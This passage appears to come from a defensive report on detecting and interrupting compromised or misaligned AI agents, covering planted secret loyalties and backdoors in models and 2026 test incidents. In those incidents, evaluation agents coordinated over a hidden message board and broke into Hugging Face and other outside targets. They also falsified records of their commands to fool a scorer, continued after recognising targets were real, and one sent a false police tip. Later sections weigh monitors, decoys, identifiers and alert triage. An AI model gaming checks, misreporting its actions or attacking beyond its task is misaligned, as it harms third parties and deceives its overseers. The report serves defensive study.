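This is more of a hope than a tested method. A model also needs to represent a government to answer questions about it, so finding that representation doesn't prove loyalty. The defender would have to show that the model gives that government's interests special weight when it decides what to do. Narrow loyalties may involve little deliberation, which could be why Lamerton and Roger found nothing in the models' supposed private notes until they revealed both the principal and the condition. Their models didn't need to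 weigh opportunities, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a broader loyalty would be visible.

### How hard is a loyalty to instil?

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three conditions that must all hold before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe. One is that the principal can train the model to be loyal, and researchers disagree about how difficult that would be.

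Some think it would be fairly easy to plant a secret loyalty in a model. A large model has already learned who the major governments and companies are and roughly what they want. Its training data also includes many accounts of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who promoted an interest while appearing neutral. A user can prompt a model to play such a part, so training might need only to make it do so permanently or in response to a cue.

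Others reply that a model can know how a loyal agent would behave without being disposed to behave that way. A loyal model would have to pursue the goal in situations unlike any in its training and judge the risk of discovery each time. On this view, simple backdoors are a poor guide to how much effort it would take to plant a secret loyalty. Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with about 250 documents, even in a model with 13 billion parameters, but as Matsuoka notes, it only made the model produce gibberish.

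The experiments partly support both sides. Clarke and colleagues trained models on the obsolete names of American birds, and the models then answered unrelated questions in the manner of somebody from the nineteenth century. With clean examples added, one model did this in 71.9 per cent of its answers to prompts with the trigger. A narrow set of examples can therefore produce a much broader change, at least in how a model talks, but a model doesn't need a plan to talk this way.

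Lamerton and Roger made a more direct comparison between a simple backdoor and the secret loyalty they trained into a model. The backdoor, with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty used about 60,000 and still appeared only 70 per cent of the time. They attribute the gap to the loyalty's more complicated behaviour, but the trigger also differed, and the loyalty had to overcome the model's training against encouraging violence. A loyalty that never required the model to do anything obviously wrong might be easier to instil.

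*AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes a middle position on timing. It says basic backdoors are already feasible, but current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker across many situations. It expects they may gain these abilities soon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked for days without anyone directing their steps, so the supposed lack of agency is no longer very reassuring.

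If a broad loyalty needs tens of thousands of revealing examples, a developer that screens its training data has a good chance of finding some of them. If a small or innocent-looking set is enough, the developer will have to find the loyalty in the finished model, where black-box audits have so far done badly. Attackers also face a difficulty, because they need the model to adopt one particular goal and keep it. An attacker who gets this slightly wrong could end up with a model that is loyal to nobody and has learned to hide its goals.

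## The 2026 testing incidents: agents acting with no outside director

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had directed them to attack the company. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in their own security tests had also attacked outsiders.

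All of these were misaligned agents and self-contained threats, but they differed in how much communication there was to observe. OpenAI's agents sent one another tens of thousands of messages, whereas each of Anthropic's worked alone.

### How OpenAI's agents found one another

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

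Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings and join the discussion.

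OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service that supplied software packages and could leave text there for each other. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used it to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its private reasoning.

This account of the agents' behaviour comes mostly from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let three researchers spend six days on its premises and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

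### Orders from other agents

The agents soon divided up the work. The one that had started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

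Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' chances of passing but might help the rest. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work, though they still had conflicts.

On 10 July, an agent found access credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public view, checked that they worked and shared them with the other agents. The agents got past the restrictions on their internet access and Hugging Face's defences, and on 11 July they began running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but expected it to help everyone cheat and were inclined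 to help their peers. METR's report also describes an agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

The orders came only from other agents in the group. A few agents handed out jobs and most of the others accepted them, so other agents partly steered each one, but nobody steered the group as a whole. Of the structures Ee and colleagues list, the group was closest to the swarm, although its agents didn't vote.

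Inside Hugging Face, however, the attack used an ordinary command-and-control (C2) channel. An agent put a small program on the compromised servers that checked a public dataset for commands every five seconds and posted the results to the same dataset. The program was a remotely steered implant, and the agents running at OpenAI controlled it. Hugging Face could cut it off like any other such implant, but doing so left the agents running.

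At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, partway through the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects some outside process ended them, but doesn't know what it was. The remaining agents kept going for another day and a half, collecting more credentials and copying private source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,892 actions for 12 July, down from 7,677 the day before. Losing the coordinators may have slowed the attack, but there were also far fewer agents left to carry it out.

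### The motive METR inferred

Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to its timeline of the attack, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already calculate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to also check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they were looking for a way to fool it.

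METR's explanation fits the behaviour better, because agents that could already calculate the answers had little reason to steal them. But the agents were wrong about the scorer. Hundreds of them attacked a company to get round a check that OpenAI had not set up, when they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

METR had unusually good access, but its conclusions about motive are less certain than its counts. Three people could not read all the text, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

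The agents' willingness to cheat seems to have come partly from training. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks this led some of them to improvise their own channels when the tool was missing. Neither behaviour was planted deliberately, unlike the loyalties described in the previous section.

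An earlier message board had existed since May. OpenAI erased it on 6 July while rebuilding the package service, and agents set up a new one two days later. The research model had been in training while the earlier board was in use, so it had probably learned to look for one, and deleting the messages could not remove that habit.

### Nine days to connect the two investigations

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. According to noze, the company's security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody gave them enough priority to connect them in time. The agents first got data out of a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, and the company shut them out on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its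 alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face combined its own records with logs it recovered from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions, far too many to analyse by hand. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused much of the analysis because of their safety rules. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead.

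When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible, or even which model they used. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved either, though it had come across signs of trouble several times:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
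- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents had crashed the package service, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its security tests on 7 July.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI led staff back to ExploitGym.
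- On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of data to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The alert that started its investigation was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

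OpenAI could have learned a great deal from the message board, where the agents discussed their plans. A monitor at the edge of the network would have missed this traffic because it stayed between the agents and a service they were allowed to use. Some staff saw the board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise its importance.

The agents' own records were also less reliable than usual. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR read, agents had falsified the record of a command they ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than a person. But if the agents had gone further, they could have misled an investigator who relied only on those transcripts.

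Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting the agents' access on 13 July, but agents at OpenAI carried on. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and blocked the evaluation from starting again. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the research model. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so it could have switched them off at any time, but it didn't know that it needed to.

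OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate. In June, its staff saw a warning and let the run continue, so a second change may matter as much as the monitoring. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

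### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. It eventually found four incidents, all in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Each test required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
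|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and data from a company that shared a fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
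| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

According to Anthropic's September assessment, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, and none tried to coordinate with another. Defenders had no message board to find or controller to cut off. The only outside traffic that could have revealed the agents was their connections to their targets.

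To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account with the software library, which required an email address. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an address, and eventually found a free email service that the library accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package, including a scanner that a security company used to check packages for malicious code. The model then used credentials from that scanner to get into the company's database.

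Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began reviewing records of 141,006 test runs and stopped all its security tests. It identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from about three months before, in April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

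The fourth incident, involving Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed some of the transcripts. It discovered the case in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these and found no other case as serious.

These searches came too late to stop any of the attacks. The software library's own security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it. The internal research model stopped by itself. Opus 4.7 did not stop in any of its four runs, even though it had recognised that its target was real.

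### The UK institute's test and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual amounts or patterns of data leaving its research systems during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes this to sustained action by agents against real people and organisations. AISI made the incident public a week later.

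Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm. The data transfers exposed the agents' activity. The internet connection itself would not have looked wrong, because the agents had a legitimate reason to use it.

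AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In both OpenAI's and AISI's tests, agents attacked outsiders after failing to find a permitted way to finish the task. Two of Anthropic's incidents also began when a model had trouble reaching its fictional target.

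A much smaller action took longer to come to light. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system marked it as spam. The incident came to light about two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Submitting one web form produces almost no traffic, and a recipient who takes it for spam has no reason to ask where it came from.

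On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension should prevent similar actions in those evaluations if the block works, but it doesn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of the actions happened.

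### What changed the rate of attack

Anthropic and AISI both replayed their incidents to see what would have made the models behave differently. The usual method is to restart a model partway through the record, change something it sees, and count how often it still attacks. OpenAI ran a related test that varied the models' instructions and measured how often they broke into systems outside their task.

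| What the researchers changed | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Fell significantly |
| Gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was not in a simulation | Little change |
| Gave Mythos 5 unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet | Stopped |
| Told the model in AISI's replay that its target was a real, unrelated person | No reduction |
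| Ran OpenAI's models with the software and instructions its customers get | Could fall more than a hundredfold |
| Replaced Mythos 5 with Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's replica | Fell from about 80 to 30 per cent |

Telling a model that a real person or company might suffer did little to stop it from attacking. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm when it saw clearer signs that the target was real, but it usually attacked anyway. AISI found a similar pattern in its October study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, where the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A model's answers to moral questions may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do during a task.

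Information about permission worked better for Opus 4.7. The model had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and none of the four Anthropic prompts said which systems were off limits. A clear list of permitted targets is therefore worth including, though it won't stop every model. ExploitGym's instructions told OpenAI's agents to use only the intended flaw, but the agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule.

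The improvement in newer Claude models is encouraging but hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The models may have become more careful or better at recognising tests, but only greater care would protect a real target.

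The internal research model's decision to stop may also have been lucky. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same record, it kept attacking in most of the replays, so one good outcome is weak evidence of how a model will usually behave.

Anthropic changed its mind about the Mythos 5 case as well. In July, it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the model was ignoring strong evidence to the contrary in order to finish the task. A new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning also accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake, and so missed the incident. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour when the company tested them afterwards.

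## How detection differs across the cases

This table answers the first section's four questions for each case and lists the evidence a defender could find.

| Case | Source of the purpose | Who chooses the next step | Where inference runs | What must leave | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Its makers, once | Code written in advance | No model | Nothing | Host activity |
| SUNBURST | Operators, continually | Operators | No model | Requests for orders, stolen files | Control traffic, data leaving, host activity |
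| SesameOp | Operators, continually | Operators | No model | Requests for orders, results | Control traffic that resembles inference traffic, host activity |
| Agent Commander | Operator, task by task | The assistant, within each task | The assistant's usual model | Requests for tasks, results | Control traffic, data leaving, tool calls |
| GTG-1002 | Operators, stage by stage | Claude, within each stage | Anthropic's servers | Stolen data | Inference traffic, data leaving, host activity |
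| CLOSEDQUORUM | Its developer, once | Up to four models, by vote | Providers' servers | Requests to the models, stolen passwords | Inference traffic, data leaving, host activity |
| Laboratory worm | Its makers, once | The worm's model | Captured machines, by design | Nothing, if the model runs inside the network | Host activity, inference traffic between machines |
| AgentWorm | Its makers, once, though one payload fetches orders | Each assistant | Each assistant's usual model | Messages to other assistants | Tool calls, altered settings, control traffic for one payload |
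| Dormant rule | Whoever planted it, once | The rule | Wherever the agent's model runs | Depends on the rule | Tool calls after the trigger, traces in the model if the rule is in its weights |
| Secret loyalty | Training | The model | Wherever the model runs | Depends on the task | Traces in the model, tool calls |
| OpenAI's test agents | Their own reading of the test | The agents, some directing others | OpenAI's servers | Attacks on outside systems | Tool calls, messages between agents, control traffic inside Hugging Face |
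| Anthropic's test agents | Their own reading of the test | Each agent | Anthropic's servers | Attacks on outside systems | Tool calls, written reasoning |

Inference traffic means requests to a model and its replies. Tool calls are the actions an agent takes through its harness, such as sending an email or running a command. Traces in the model include unusual internal activity and revealing answers to an auditor's questions.

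Steering leaves a link that defenders can look for. Without one, they have to examine the machine, the agent's actions or the model itself.

Some cases fit this pattern only loosely. GTG-1002's victims probably could not see its orders. Nobody outside was directing CLOSEDQUORUM or OpenAI's agents, but they still produced traffic that defenders could look for.

The evidence is also spread across organisations. A company that rents a model can log its agent's tool calls but can't inspect the weights. The provider can inspect the weights and read the requests, but may not know which actions the company has authorised.

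### What a clean network result is worth

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and 100 are compromised, 50 of them remotely steered and 50 self-contained. A network detector catches 90 per cent of the steered agents and none of the self-contained ones, and it never raises a false alarm. These figures are invented, and the assumption of no false alarms is optimistic.

The detector flags 45 agents. That leaves 9,955 with a clean result, including five steered agents that it missed and all 50 self-contained ones. The chance that an agent with a clean result is compromised is therefore

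$$\frac{5+50}{10{,}000-45}=\frac{55}{9{,}955}\approx 0.55\%.$$

The chance that an agent is compromised is 1 per cent before the test, and a clean result lowers it by a little under half. About 91 per cent of the compromised agents that pass the test are self-contained.

Improving the detector to catch every steered agent would only lower the risk from 0.55 to about 0.50 per cent. Adding a second method that found 40 per cent of the self-contained agents would lower it from 0.55 to 0.35 per cent. But such a method would probably raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 9,900 harmless agents, the company would have to investigate those 99 along with the 20 compromised agents it found.

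The risk after a clean result also depends on how many attackers rely on steering. If 80 of the 100 compromised agents were self-contained, it would be 0.82 per cent. The network detector would still be worth running because it finds steered agents using few resources, but the company shouldn't treat unflagged agents as cleared.

### Identifiers for agents

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend several methods that do not need a control channel. One is to give each agent a permanent identifier, which it presents in a digitally signed token to the services it uses. The token also lists who runs the agent, which model it uses and what it is allowed to do. A registry lets each service check that the token is valid and that nobody has revoked it.

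They illustrate this with an invented hospital agent that submits claims to an insurer. While submitting one, the agent starts to request the patient's past insurance records, which its token does not cover. The insurer blocks the agent, contacts the hospital and warns other organisations about the agent's identifier. The hospital then finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. The insurer would have caught the agent whether it was taking orders remotely or following a saved instruction, because detection depended only on the request.

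There is little evidence yet of how well monitoring agents through their identifiers works in practice. Microsoft's Entra software already lets administrators watch identified agents for failed access attempts and sudden increases in sign-ins, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues give no figures for how many compromised agents such monitoring finds. They expect identifiers to be useful mainly in combination with other evidence.

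A valid identifier does not show that an agent is trustworthy. The office agent that copies out contracts may have permission to email anyone, and the attacker who receives the contracts won't report it. Agents that attackers run themselves will mostly have no identifier, but a missing identifier is informative only once most legitimate agents have one, and for now there are dozens of incompatible schemes. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look just like a person.

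Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its servers in July 2026. It could have found out from identifiers only if the agents had presented them during the attack, and they probably would not have, because they were using stolen credentials.

### Decoys

A decoy is a resource that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a fake server, password or document. Any contact with it is suspicious, so it should raise very few false alarms.

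Decoys can also be designed to recognise AI agents. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, modified a decoy login server to display instructions that a language model might follow but a person or simple program would almost certainly ignore. The server also measured how quickly each visitor replied. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen visitors looked like AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of them.

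Those numbers are weak evidence of how common attacks by agents are. An exposed login server mostly attracts programs that scan the internet for easy targets, and Palisade's decoy could detect only fully autonomous agents. An attacker could also slow an agent's replies to make it look human.

For a self-contained agent already inside a company, a decoy is better placed where the company's agents are not supposed to go. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an AI company could leave files that look like model weights and set off an alarm when anyone reads or moves them. This would catch a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one. Fake credentials are especially useful because an attacker must try them to find out whether they work. At Grafana Labs, a software company, a fake credential exposed a real attack when the intruder tested it. OpenAI's agents also tested the credentials they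 found, so a few fakes among them might have raised an alarm before the break-in.

People are bad at avoiding decoys. In the Tularosa study, professional security testers attacked a network that mixed real and fake systems, and 52 per cent of their commands went to the fakes. AI agents may do better, particularly if their operators tell them to check for signs of deception. Newer Claude models remark more often that they are being tested, which suggests an unconvincing decoy might not fool them for long.

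A decoy also can't catch an agent that never touches it. An agent following a planted rule to forward contracts may open only the contracts folder, where it is supposed to work. But a harmless agent that searches every file it can open might set off the alarm, so a company would need to keep decoys out of such searches. Simple decoys are cheap, though. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that a collection of fake files and credentials would cost about $50 to set up and $1,200 a year to run.

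### Automated triage of alerts

Both host monitoring and decoys produce alerts, which are useful only if someone reads them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a finding by Tariq and colleagues that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67 per cent of them, about 3,000, unread.

Unread alerts matter a great deal for an agent that makes many attempts. Suppose an agent takes 20 suspicious steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing an alert. The chance of at least one alert is 64 per cent. If the team reads only a third of its alerts, the chance that it sees one falls to

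$$1-(1-0.05\times 0.33)^{20}\approx 28\%.$$

Automated triage uses a model to filter alerts, gather related evidence and decide which alerts a person should see first. In a controlled test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and were more accurate. If "faster" means that each investigation took that much less time, a team that now reads a third of its alerts could read 60 to 85 per cent. In the example, the team's chance of seeing an alert about the agent would rise to between 46 and 58 per cent.

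The calculation is optimistic in treating the steps as independent. An agent that finds one method the monitoring doesn't recognise can keep using it, and triage cannot help with steps that cause no alert.

The triage model can also dismiss a real attack as harmless, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the records it reads. Anthropic's reasoning monitor made a related mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's argument that its targets were simulated. A triage model should therefore see what the agent did as well as the agent's explanation, and people should check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

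Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend letting such a system make decisions on its own only after it has proved reliable in the organisation that uses it. In one exercise they cite, analysts began by reviewing every output and gradually let the system handle routine cases. The number of alerts that needed a person fell by half, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes.

### Pooled reports from providers

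A model provider can see an attack at its source, but attackers may divide the work among several providers. Jones and colleagues found that Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus together produced malicious code in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for either model alone. Attackers have also combined models outside the laboratory, using Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government.

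Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a common format for public warnings about malicious agents, which would list the exact model version, the software around it, how the attackers got past its safety training, and how much of the work the agent did. Warnings would prioritize methods and tools over file signatures and network addresses, which agents can easily change. PROMPTFLUX, a malware family that Google found in 2025, was built to have a model rewrite its code every hour, so a signature for one copy would soon be useless.

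The other proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which model companies and cloud providers would combine their evidence and coordinate warnings. It would help with self-contained threats that rent their models, such as CLOSEDQUORUM.

The exchange doesn't exist, so the evidence comes from similar bodies. The Global Signal Exchange, which covers online fraud, has grown from 40 million shared signals to more than 700 million, and about 60 per cent of them were new to the organisations receiving them. A programme for American electricity companies automatically collects network records from about 70 per cent of the market. These examples suggest that competitors will share data about a shared threat. But fraud signals such as scam web addresses are much less sensitive than customers' conversations with a model, and privacy and competition law may limit what providers can share.

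Companies may also be slower to report their own misaligned agents than attacks by others. Providers also can't report what they haven't noticed, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The exchange would not cover agents that use a model running on hardware the attacker controls, though a cloud company might notice the computing load if the attacker rented the machine.

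### What agents left behind in real intrusions

By late 2026, investigators had started to describe what AI agents do on victims' machines. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), of Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group Unit 42, report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that agents in real campaigns left "distinct operational traces".

*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Unit 42's findings from more than ten campaigns it tracked between July and September 2026. In each, attackers got in through a vulnerable web application and then handed the work to an agent. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity.

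That is one new command every 10.5 seconds on average, much slower than the 1.4-second median across the agents' work. The agent probably worked in bursts, perhaps pausing while its model planned or a person gave instructions. A defender who only counted commands per hour could miss the bursts, so measuring the gaps between commands is better.

The agents also organised their commands under headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half the campaigns, their scripts included notes explaining what the agents were doing and why. An investigator can learn an agent's aim directly from these notes, which is rarely possible with a conventional attack tool. But the agents wrote new code for each job, so investigators could not reliably use the traces to identify who was behind an attack.

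People set the objectives in these campaigns, so the agents were remotely steered. But the traces came from how the agents worked rather than from their orders, so a self-contained agent of the same kind would probably leave them too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also describes attackers using agent software for "machine-speed intrusions".

An attacker can hide these traces by adding delays and deleting the notes. A company's own agents may also work quickly and write tidy comments, so the traces are better evidence that an agent is present than that it is malicious. They are most useful on machines where no agent should be running, such as a public web server.

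*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The confirmed breaches were at universities and emergency services, where the attacker took medical and personal data. Acronis found that the agents produced a lot of output, made frequent mistakes and strayed from their instructions. They skipped a Honduran military base because they had classified it as out of scope.

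Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws. The operator had to use weaker models on local hardware, altered not to refuse. This moved the most incriminating requests out of the providers' sight. The providers could still see the earlier refusals, and repeated refusals from one customer would be useful to report to an exchange.

Sometimes an agent's mistake exposes it. breached.company describes an earlier Unit 42 case in which an agent accidentally published its operator's working folder on the internet, including access keys, lists of targets and logs of the attacks. The operator had been sending it orders through the messaging service Telegram, but researchers did not find the operation through that channel. According to IT Brew, the campaign obtained only some basic data from a couple of organisations. Investigators are more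 likely to find careless attackers, so these cases may exaggerate how much evidence agents usually leave.

### Harm without anything leaving

The lack of a control channel arguably matters less than the worked example implies, because most self-contained agents still have to send something out to do harm. This holds for theft, where limits on outgoing data can help whether or not anyone is sending the agent orders.

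To allow for this in the example, suppose that 30 of the 50 self-contained agents are stealing data, and that monitoring outgoing data catches half of those 30 without false alarms. The company now finds 15 more compromised agents, and the risk after a clean result falls from 0.55 to 0.40 per cent. But 20 of the 40 compromised agents still undetected can do their damage without sending anything out.

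Theft is harder to spot if the agent selects what to send, as a small local model could. SparkCat, a conventional malware campaign on phones, did a simple version of this by searching victims' photographs for cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases and uploading only the matching images. A language model could do the same with a company's documents. If it reduced 50 gigabytes of files to a 50-kilobyte summary, it would send a millionth of the data, too little to trigger a volume limit.

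Several kinds of harm require nothing to leave at all:

- Sabotage, as in Stuxnet's attack on an isolated plant.
- Deletion, the aim of the instruction planted in Amazon's coding assistant and of the destructive rule in Shai-Hulud 2.0.
- Falsified records, such as altered figures in a ledger that the agent is allowed to edit.
- Deliberately weak work, such as code with hidden flaws or advice that favours a secret principal.

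An agent that rents its model still sends requests to the provider while doing any of this, but the requests may look like ordinary editing or programming.

For these harms, the best evidence is the record of what the agent changed. A company can log every tool call and store the log where the agent can't edit it, which matters because OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own commands. It makes sense to start with agents that can run any command, because Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's security tests, found in its own experiments that this freedom made offensive actions more likely.

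A log of tool calls may show that an agent edited the ledger but not whether the new figure is wrong. To check the figure, somebody has to compare it with a record the agent could not change, such as the bank's statement. Bad advice is harder to detect because there may be no correct answer to compare it with, so an auditor would need to look for a pattern across many decisions.

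## How interruption differs across the cases

When a defender cuts a compromised agent's outside connection, the agent may stall, fall back on its last orders or carry on. The result depends on the agent and on how much the defender cuts. Blocking an attacker's server stops new orders but leaves the agent's other connections working. Disconnecting the whole network from the internet also cuts the agent off from any rented model, outside targets and the destination for stolen data.

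### Stall, fall back or carry on

| Case | Only the orders stop | The internet connection goes too | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Carries on | Carries on | Its code |
| SUNBURST | Stalls | Stalls | Its code |
| SesameOp | Stalls | Stalls | Inference from its code |
| Agent Commander | Falls back on its last task | Stalls if the assistant rents its model | Inference |
| GTG-1002 | Falls back on the last approved stage | Stalls if the attackers lose Claude | Inference |
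| CLOSEDQUORUM | Has no orders to lose | Stalls | Inference from its code |
| Laboratory worm | Has no orders to lose | Carries on if it has a model inside the network | Inference |
| AgentWorm | Carries on, except for the payload that fetches orders | Stalls if the assistants rent their models | Inference, though its instructions survived restarts in tests |
| Dormant rule | Stays dormant until its trigger occurs | Depends on the rule and the model | Inference |
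| Secret loyalty | Carries on | Carries on if the model runs locally | Inference |
| OpenAI's test agents | Have no outside orders to lose | Carry on, without their outside targets | Partly observed |
| Anthropic's test agents | Have no orders to lose | Carry on, without their outside targets | Inference |

Most of these entries are inferences because nobody has cut the connection and watched what happened. They are most reliable for Stuxnet and SUNBURST, which could do only what their code allowed. The CLOSEDQUORUM entry rests on Fetterman's reading of its code, because Talos never saw the implant stall. A hijacked assistant is harder to predict because its response to a failed connection depends on its model's output. It might retry, give up or look for another way out.

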